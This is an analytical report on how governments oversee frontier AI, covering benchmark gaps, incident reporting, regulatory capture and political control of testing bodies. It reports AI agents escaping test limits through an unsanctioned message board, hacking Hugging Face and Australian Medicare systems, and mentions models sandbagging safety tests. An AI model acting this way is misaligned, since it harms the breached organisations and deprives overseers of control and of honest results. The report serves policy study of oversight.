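Very few AI safety tests are designed to find unexpected problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 check for known problems in predetermined ways. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers already expect. Only two could uncover entirely unforeseen behaviour, one by having language models write new tests and the other by having several models interact. About a third of the 210 came with a statement of which risks they left out, and adding one to the rest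 would be an easy improvement.

More tests will not help much if they measure the wrong thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found mixed evidence for several of the traits that could lead to loss of control. Many evaluations do not clearly define the trait they are meant to measure, and a model may pass a safety test by deliberately underperforming.

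### What government documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied the repository's 24 categories to 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each document mentioned a risk and whether it set out detailed measures against it.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
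|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

These counts show what officials and legislators wrote about, not what the law covers. The documents include proposals that never passed and exclude general laws that also apply to AI. This matters most in finance. A separate panel of 272 experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only a fifth of the documents on fraud and targeted manipulation mention the sector. American banks already have several regulators, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Existing laws less clearly cover AI agents colluding with one another,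 so the fact that only nine documents mention such interactions probably does reflect neglect.

### Narrow and broad bodies

A government that finds gaps like these can either widen its testing body's remit or keep it narrow and rely on other agencies to cover the other risks.

A body that covers fewer risks can study each in more depth. If AISI divided its roughly 90 technical staff equally among the 24 categories, each would get fewer than four people, and the American centre could assign about one to each. Four people could not build new hacking tests as fast as models learn to pass the old ones. A clear purpose also makes it easier for a minister to judge whether the body is doing its job. A narrow remit may help a body survive politically too, because parties that disagree about bias or online speech can agree that novices should not be able to make anthrax. AISI has outlasted the government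 that founded it, although *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Equality, privacy and financial regulators also already exist, and they know their subjects better than a team of model testers would.

All this assumes that somebody else covers the other harms, and a government has to check this for each one. The assumption is reasonable for bank lending, because a financial regulator can examine how a bank uses a model to approve loans. It fails for discrimination by frontier models, which no British body appears to test for before release.

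The first argument for a body that examines a broad range of risks is that some harms fall into several categories. An agent that breaks into a health agency's computers without being told to is a hacking problem, a control problem and possibly a privacy problem. A team that asks only whether criminals could use the model for hacking may never ask whether the model would hack without being told to. Other regulators also lack a testing body's access to unreleased models. And people who worry mainly about their jobs or about unfair treatment may trust a body less if it examines neither, although there is little direct evidence of this.

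A broad remit helps only if the government funds the work and managers assign people to the less prestigious subjects. Otherwise it could do harm, because other agencies may stop examining a risk once it is in another body's remit.

A compromise is probably better, with several specialised bodies sharing access to models. AISI could keep its agreements with developers, and the equality regulator could ask AISI to run a particular test or to let the regulator's staff run one on AISI's machines. The agreements would have to allow this, and some companies might object to giving access to a regulator that can take them to court. A coordinator would keep the list of risks, name a body responsible for each and publish the ones that nobody had taken on. It would also need money to commission work on those risks, since they can remain uncovered for years even after being published.

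Britain has tried something similar by giving each type of emergency, such as floods or pandemics, a lead department. In 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended ending this system for emergencies that affect the whole of society. An AI coordinator would therefore have to sit at the centre of government and keep checking the list for missing risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Andy Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could take on this job.

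### How unexpected harms come to light

Incident reports can reveal a danger that no one has designed a test for. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine of the 684 American documents mention agents working together. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

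Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar arrangement for AI developers would probably produce more reports than the threat of a fine, though it should not protect a company that hides what it knows. Incident reports work poorly for slow harms, such as the gradual concentration of power, because there is no single event to report.

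Horizon scanning is a way to look for such harms in advance. Officials gather early signs from research, companies and the press, and ask experts which ones deserve attention. The 272 experts in the American comparison took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, so the most senior person has less influence over the rest. They rated 24 known categories. Such ratings help to set priorities, but a government that wants to find risks outside the known categories has to begin with an open question.

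Advisers can also send unrequested warnings, as the EU's Scientific Panel can with its alerts. Public consultation reaches people who notice harms in their own work, such as a teacher whose pupils have stopped writing first drafts. It also attracts organised lobbies, so the number of replies on a subject is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues suggest a more technical version, a portal where outsiders can report model failures and get credit for finding them.

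### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent entered Australian government computers in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files on a statistics site for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own account:

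- **18 June:** The agent finds a way to make the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a password. It reaches four government systems in all.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI sends a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
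- **11 September:** Staff read the email.
- **15 September:** The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency.
- **22 September:** The agency contacts OpenAI for details.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

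The 84 days before the email consisted of two delays. For about eight weeks OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for almost four more it knew and did not tell Australia. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second. Shortening the first would require better monitoring of agents during training and testing, or a duty to search old records whenever a new kind of incident occurs. The agency then took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, citing officials' emails and texts. Governments that want companies to report quickly need to give them an address that someone monitors around the clock.

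Existing laws might not have covered the case. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt. Any report would have gone to officials in California. Incident laws should require the developer to tell the victim as well as its own regulator.

OpenAI has since become more open. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting problems inside the company. OpenAI published the six incidents in mid-September, and they were the first reports under its new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed four more in October. Two of them were "critical", and the company did not discover or disclose them until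 months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

These disclosures are worth having, but the company decides what goes into them. Early in September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outsiders can't tell how many other incidents remain unknown. A company that publishes its failures may also look more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. Requiring all developers to report failures would remove that disadvantage.

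### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 about a danger that the 2025 benchmarks had missed. The government published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript.

In the first passage, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that the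 potential for harm was significant. Burnham went further than the passages he read, saying that the prospect of AI improving itself without people seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months".

The letter is some evidence for a specialised body, because AISI had staff who study autonomous systems and could take a warning straight to the prime minister. It is also evidence against making the body's remit too narrow, because a scheme that covers only hacking, like the American one, would not test whether a model can do AI research.

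Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Openness includes reporting incidents rapidly, and verification might involve placing independent experts inside the companies. The law does not yet require any of this. If an AI agent broke into a British agency's computers and nobody there noticed, the agency would still depend on the developer to report the break-in.

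## How companies gain influence over their overseers

A government that depends on developers for incident reports, early access to models and some of its staff has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them, and AISI has done much of its work in this way. But the same dependence lets companies influence what an oversight body looks for and what it is willing to publish. The body is captured if companies use this influence to consistently shift its decisions away from the public interest and towards their own.

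### What counts as capture

People often call an agency captured when it has merely made a decision that an industry liked. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. In their definition, regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and made to serve the companies it covers, and those companies must have meant this to happen and worked for it. One bad decision is therefore not enough, and an industry that profits from an official's honest mistake has captured nobody. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

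1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for other people to dispute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate efforts by the industry to bring about the shift, strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing rule would bring the public $100 million a year in benefits and cost $40 million. After the companies have influenced it, the rule brings $50 million and costs $30 million. This is weak capture, because the public has lost two-thirds of the net gain but is still better off than with no rule. If the rule instead brought $10 million and cost $40 million, it would be strong capture, and the public would be better off scrapping the rule or starting again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture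 is much rarer.

Earlier writers on regulatory capture worried mainly about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. In AI, companies might keep out competitors through a licence that only three developers could afford, or weaken the rules through a compulsory test that no model ever fails. Companies can also capture a body with no legal powers, such as AISI, by distorting its findings or advice.

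Regulatory capture is hard to prove. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that successive drafts diluted the EU's Code of Practice until its protections for human rights became optional. This change is easy to show because the drafts are public. Whether it went against the public interest is disputed, since there is a reasonable argument that a code for the most advanced models should concentrate on risks specific to them. It is harder still to show that companies caused the change. They certainly lobbied, but the Commission's president was also calling for less regulation, and it is unclear how much each contributed. Capture is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

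New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they doubt any case indisputably meets it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to American air routes, comes closest. Their standard is appropriate for accusing an agency of capture but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. For example, a government can require officials to declare job offers without first proving that any of them has traded a decision for a job.

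Lobbying can leave the public better off. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imagined model that breaks into computer networks, tells the government's testers that their simulated network had a fault that made its defences too weak. If the testers check, find the fault and lower their estimate of the danger, their agreement with the company is honest. If they lower it without checking because they want early access to the next model, and do the same with later models, the company is capturing them. The published estimate could be the same in both cases, so outsiders need to know how the testers reached it.

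### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although the article never uses that phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), this is because a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers.

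If a safety rule cost five developers $200 million each and was worth $5 to each of 300 million people, the public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule would be worth having. But each company would have $200 million at stake and could hire people to fight the rule full-time, whereas hardly anyone would study a draft law to protect $5.

Frontier AI fits this account fairly well, since it has few producers and many people who bear the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that rapid change and industry's greater knowledge make capture more likely, because lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it. The account fits less well for people who expect AI to take their jobs or endanger their children, since they have much more than $5 at stake and may well organise.

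Stigler also recommended inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this method because nearly every policy benefits somebody. As an older example of diagnosing capture too hastily, they cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that Olney expected them to.

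### When an official hides a finding

Stigler treats the government as a single body. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) separates the politicians who make decisions from the agency that informs them. The company knows something about itself that the politicians don't, and the agency sometimes discovers it. If the agency reports it, the politicians can act on it and the company loses money. The company would therefore pay the agency to stay silent, up to the amount it stands to lose.

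In a simple version, the official hides the finding when

k × G > s

where G is what the company gains from silence, k is the value to the official of each dollar the company spends, and s is the official's stake in reporting.

Suppose an official discovers a flaw that would delay Heron's release and cost the developer $50 million. Bribery is a crime, so any reward has to be indirect, such as a well-paid job later, and is worth much less to the official than it costs the company. If each dollar the company spends is worth two cents to the official, it can offer a reward worth at most $1 million to them. Reporting the flaw would be worth $200,000 to the official in reputation and promotion. Hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery, which would cost the official $2 million in future earnings, or $200,000 on average. Hiding the flaw would therefore cost the official $400,000 on average, which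 is less than the company could offer for silence.

| Change | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| The finding costs the company $15 million instead of $50 million | The best offer is worth $300,000, so the official reports |
| A dollar from the company is worth less than 0.8 cents to the official | The best offer is worth less than $400,000, so the official reports |
| The chance of discovery rises above 40% | The official's stake exceeds $1 million, so the official reports |
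| Three officials know, and all must stay silent | Silence costs the company $20 million per official, or $60 million, which is more than it gains |

Laffont and Tirole emphasise the first of these changes. They argue that a government that fears capture should reduce what the industry has at stake in the agency's decisions. This can weaken oversight of frontier AI, because the surest way to reduce the stakes is to give the overseer weaker powers, and some findings should have serious consequences for a company. The other three changes do not affect those powers.

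The calculation assumes that officials can be bought, and many would refuse any offer. But a company may never have to make one, since an official who hopes for a job there can guess what would help them get it.

A company may be able to influence its regulator without offering money or jobs. In Agrell and Gautier's *A theory of soft capture* (2010), the agency has to pay for its own investigation, while the company offers it less accurate information for free. The agency saves effort by passing the company's information on to politicians, who can't tell where it came from. The company benefits because the politicians know less about it.

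Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. If the government's own tests are right 90% of the time, a result of "safe" reduces that chance to 10%. If the agency has instead relied on company tests that are right only 60% of the time, a result of "safe" reduces the chance only to 40%, but the minister still believes it is 10%.

Agrell and Gautier describe two cases in which regulators relied on work supplied by industry. When American officials regulated vinyl chloride, a toxic industrial chemical, in 1974, they used an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. It actually cost between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the energy regulator endorsed compensation rules for power cuts that the electricity companies' own association had written. When parliament later demanded independent rules, the regulator proposed rules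 that kept the association's structure and amounts. An underfunded AI testing body could easily behave the same way, even if all its employees were honest.

### What AI policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies were influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

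| Channel | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or selecting favourable ones | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
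| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm was the only goal that nearly all of them named, so Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a definite account of the public interest, would be hard to satisfy.

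The ranking reflects what 17 informed people noticed, so a channel that works in private may rank low only because it is hard to see. The sample was not random and included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Enforcement hardly came up because no rules on such models were in force in early 2024.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves and in only 3% of those from a systematic search of Reuters coverage, so the frequencies depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. They also count breaking existing law as a mechanism of capture, while Carpenter and Moss would count it only if it changed how officials made or applied the rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture there is.

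Companies' spending on lobbying and elections is easier to measure than other forms of influence. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million when it launched in August 2025. That is ten times what Congress gave the American testing centre for fiscal 2026.

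The companies don't all want the same policies, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Spending on opposing sides may partly cancel out, but it can still leave legislators hearing mainly from AI companies.

### Company data, access and partnerships

A developer decides what to measure, how to describe the results and what to leave out. One of the European experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4, its 2023 model, than about its earlier models, although other developers were still publishing such details at the time.

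Even so, the company's data may be the best available, and an agency that refused to read it would be badly informed. The agency's own testing capacity can also improve the information the company sends, even about AI systems the agency doesn't test. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the company volunteers information only because the agency might otherwise collect better information itself.

When access is voluntary, the possibility of losing it puts pressure on testers. If a testing body publishes an embarrassing result, the developer can send its next model late or not at all. The developer doesn't have to make this threat explicit, because the testers already know it. AISI seems to have lost early access in September 2026 more because of American policy than because of anything it had published, but the loss showed how easily a company can stop cooperating.

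AISI's record gives some reassurance. It has reported serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, and the companies have mostly kept sending it models. They may value the free expert testing more than they dislike the publicity. But AISI doesn't publish everything, and outsiders can't tell whether it has ever softened a report.

Partnerships give a government further reasons to avoid a quarrel. In February 2025 Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that then advised on former ministers' jobs, describes what it covers:

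- using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve access to government information and services;
- working with AISI to evaluate AI capabilities and security risks;
- using Anthropic's data to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy;
- supporting British start-ups and universities with Anthropic's tools.

The same document made Anthropic both a possible supplier to the government and a subject of its tests. If AISI found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could embarrass any department that had adopted the model. OpenAI signed a memorandum with Britain in July 2025, and both companies have since promised computing credits for the planned AI Biosecurity Lab.

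These agreements also have an innocent explanation. The memorandum with Anthropic is not binding, and governments routinely buy from companies they regulate. A department that uses Claude for public services has its own reason to want its faults found. The danger is greatest when the same officials are responsible for promoting the partnership and publishing the test results, as in 2025, when AISI belonged to the department that had signed the memorandum.

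### Jobs in both directions

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a job can be a better reward than a bribe. Hiring is public, so serving officials may conclude that leniency can lead to a job, whereas a bribe has to be hidden from them. The company can also defend the hire by saying it wanted the person's skills, which is often true.

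Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who launched AISI, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had never met the company alone, although its chief executive attended a round table with him in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. But ACOBA saw a reasonable concern that Anthropic might appear to gain unfair access and influence while governments were debating how to regulate AI. It imposed these conditions:

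- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office. This condition has no time limit.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to its advantage.
- For the same period, he must not advise on bids or contracts connected with the government's work, or initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.
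- His advice during that time must be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must not conflict with his work as prime minister.

The two-year conditions ran from when Sunak left office in July 2024, so only about ten months remained when ACOBA wrote its letter in September 2025. They expired before the MPs' committee called for statutory access to models and the government rejected compulsory testing. A separate ban on paid lobbying covers him for as long as he sits in Parliament. The conditions probably prevented the most obvious misuse of his contacts, but no such rules can stop serving ministers from seeing that AI companies hire former ministers.

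Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently brought up his lobbying for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The case is more troubling than Sunak's because a former official sought a specific benefit for a company he held shares in. However, a French minister with no stake in Mistral might also have wanted to protect a promising French company.

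People also move from companies into government. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before helping to build AISI, and is one of several senior AISI staff who have worked at a leading developer. Such recruits may stay loyal to old colleagues or share their assumptions. But they also know where a company's account is likely to be incomplete, and some left because they thought their employer was careless. In September 2026, Leung gave up two full-time government posts and became AISI's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An official's next employer can be a university, so it is harder to assume that every company recruit will return to industry.

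The US Tech Force borrows staff from companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir for limited terms and guarantees that they can return to their old jobs, according to GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). An engineer on leave from Meta has a stronger reason to please the company than an official who might one day work there, because Meta will decide on the engineer's next promotion. The guarantee may still be what persuades good engineers to join, and it does little harm if they modernise tax software. But engineers from Meta would have a serious conflict of interest if they tested its models or those of its competitors.

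### Why the hiring studies disagree

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms that file patent applications. They found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms where they might have wanted to work, which suggests that they were seeking a job rather than repaying an offer. This leniency lowered the quality of the patents granted.

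Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American financial law, and found that those who later joined private law firms had often been tougher enforcers. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites other studies which found that industry prefers to hire officials who were tougher than average, but also some which found that commissioners who later joined the industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office.

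The difference probably comes from what the future employer wants and can see. A patent directly benefits the firm that applies for it. One examiner largely decides whether to grant it. There are a great many such cases, few outsiders ever read them, and a poor decision may not come to light for years. A securities lawyer works on public cases against skilled opponents, so winning them shows future employers the lawyer's ability. Law firms that defend companies want people who can build a strong case, and vigorous enforcement brings those firms clients.

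AI oversight includes both kinds of job. A tester who finds and publishes a clever way past a model's safeguards is like the securities lawyer, because developers want to hire people who can find such weaknesses. An official who decides privately whether a model has reached a classified threshold is more like the patent examiner, because a favourable decision may be worth a lot of money to the company and hardly anyone can check it. If the comparison holds, a government should worry less about where testers work next than about the future employers of the people who set thresholds, choose which models to examine and edit reports before publication.

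This is still a guess based on two other professions. Researchers could test it by comparing the number of flaws testers found in models from companies that later hired them with the number they found in other models. But testing bodies employ so few people that collecting enough cases may take years.

### Shared outlook and research money

Officials can come to favour an industry because they share the outlook of the people who work in it. Von Knebel describes three ways this happens: officials see people in the industry as part of their own group, defer to those with high status, or form relationships that create loyalty. All three change officials' judgement, so officials can favour the industry without acting against their own views.

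Wei and colleagues found more evidence of deference than of group loyalty. One expert described industry figures who dismissed outside critics as out of date and claimed that "the builders" weren't worried because they understood the technology. Another thought politicians liked being close to a fashionable chief executive. No expert suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars think bank regulators did with banks before the 2008 crisis.

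But officials and engineers may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. For example, an AISI tester may share a developer's view of what a model can do because both ran the same experiments. Carpenter and Moss treat a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to bring it about. By that definition, shared confidence among former colleagues is often a shared error rather than capture, though it can do just as much damage.

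Companies also influence the researchers on whom officials rely for a second opinion. Few universities can afford the computing power to study the largest models, so academics need company money, computing credits or collaborators. This dependence can affect which subjects they study even if nobody interferes with the results. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies don't have to pay people to change their minds, because they can support those who already agree. Researchers supported in this way are sincere, and their declarations of interests wouldn't reveal that others, whose views suited the companies less, never got the money to do their work.

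Birhane and colleagues complain that large technology companies sponsor the leading conferences on the social effects of AI, including FAccT. They presented their paper, which calls the capture of AI regulation an emergency, at FAccT, so sponsorship doesn't silence every critic. It probably affects which large experiments researchers can afford to run more than what they dare to say.

### Setting the agenda

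The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed identified agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence. A company that persuades officials to ask a particular question may not care much how they answer it. According to one interview, companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States cannot win a race with China if it regulates general-purpose AI, which turns a debate about safety rules into one about national survival. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have all the figures, and compared debating them there to disputing strategy with the military on its own terms.

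Companies have also supplied the basic form of some regulation. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would adopt as its models became more capable, and other developers published similar documents. In early 2024 one expert warned that such announcements were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, though each company still writes its own.

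Anthropic may have set the agenda in this case because it had a workable idea before any legislature did. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published framework, and the law makes those promises harder to drop quietly. A critic who calls this capture would have to show that California would otherwise have passed something better, and that the companies deliberately prevented it. Wei and colleagues also caution that voluntary commitments can be beneficial.

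An earlier European case looks worse. Von Knebel recounts that only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists. He also reports that proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens disappeared from the group's guidelines in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". The group's membership made this outcome more likely from the start. The guidelines still won praise around the world, so this was at most weak capture.

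Groups other than AI companies would also like to influence an overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. These groups are also organised and have a lot to lose. A medical association that wanted to ban AI diagnosis to protect its members' incomes could influence a regulator's decisions just as a developer could, and it would probably also describe the ban as a safety measure.

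## Political control of oversight bodies

A government can influence an oversight body more directly than any lobby can, because ministers usually appoint its head, set its budget and decide what it may publish. Political control means using these powers to direct the body's findings, staff or publications. It serves whoever is in office, whereas capture serves a company. Officeholders may want a finding softened to protect an investment or sharpened to punish a company they dislike. Some political control is proper, because ministers' legal authority ultimately comes from voters.

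### The means of control

Suppose government testers confirm that Heron, the imagined model, breaks into the simulated network in seven out of ten attempts. The minister they work for would prefer a less alarming result, having just announced that Heron's developer will build a large data centre.

The minister could replace the head of the testing body, and a dismissal would also affect the staff who stay. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the loss of security clearances have taught staff in American intelligence agencies to keep quiet. A government can also take testers off the most sensitive tests without dismissing them, by revoking the clearances they need for classified work.

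The minister could cut the body's budget, though that works slowly and usually needs the legislature's consent. Changing the reporting lines is quicker. If testers must send drafts to the minister's office, the office may get a draft changed just by asking whether they are really sure of the seven. The minister could also classify the result, delay the report until Heron is on sale, or leave the testers alone and make the decision without them.

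Governments need all these powers because some directors are incompetent and some findings would help criminals. But an outsider who sees only a dismissal or a missing report often can't tell the reason for it.

A government can conceal more by stopping all reports than by holding back the bad ones. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a government publishes 90% of its reports on sound models but only 30% of those on flawed ones. Flawed models without a report then make up 14% of all models, and sound models without a report make up 8%. When a report is missing, a reader can put the chance of a serious flaw at about 64% (14 ÷ 22). If the government publishes nothing, the reader learns nothing from a missing report, and the estimate stays at 20%. A general halt also looks more even-handed, and officials might order one for an innocent reason, such as needing time to write rules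 on secrecy.

### The American centre in 2025 and 2026

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Commerce Department nevertheless told the renamed institute to conduct evaluations with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. A month later, the White House published an action plan that gave the institute a good deal of evaluation work. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, said that NIST, the institute's parent agency, should go "back to basics" on standards and leave safety evaluation alone, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. The testing continued, though the administration apparently hadn't settled what the institute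 was for.

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but changed its mind within days. Axios cites reports that officials forced Burns out after four days in the job. Mitchell's article instead describes a change of plan, and a correction withdrew its earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which is a political reason. There was also a reasonable objection to Burns, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models and its competitors' models, but recusal could have dealt with much of that conflict of interest.

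Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took the post instead. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified settings, according to NIST (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation.

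President Trump signed the executive order on testing models' hacking abilities on 2 June. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Security is a sensible reason for a pause, since attackers may learn how to use a model from a report on what it can break into, and published scores could help people work out the order's secret threshold.

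Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 26 June to ask the White House to let the centre publish again (Budd, 2026). He accepted the security reasoning, praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. Under the executive order, the agency's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd asked only that the White House allow publication "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and the centre's reports had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models.

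The centre did publish some reports that summer, although it is unclear whether the letter had any effect. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, nine days after the centre finished the work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, covers another Chinese model. The centre later assessed GLM-5.3 and issued its guidance on handling incidents. The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

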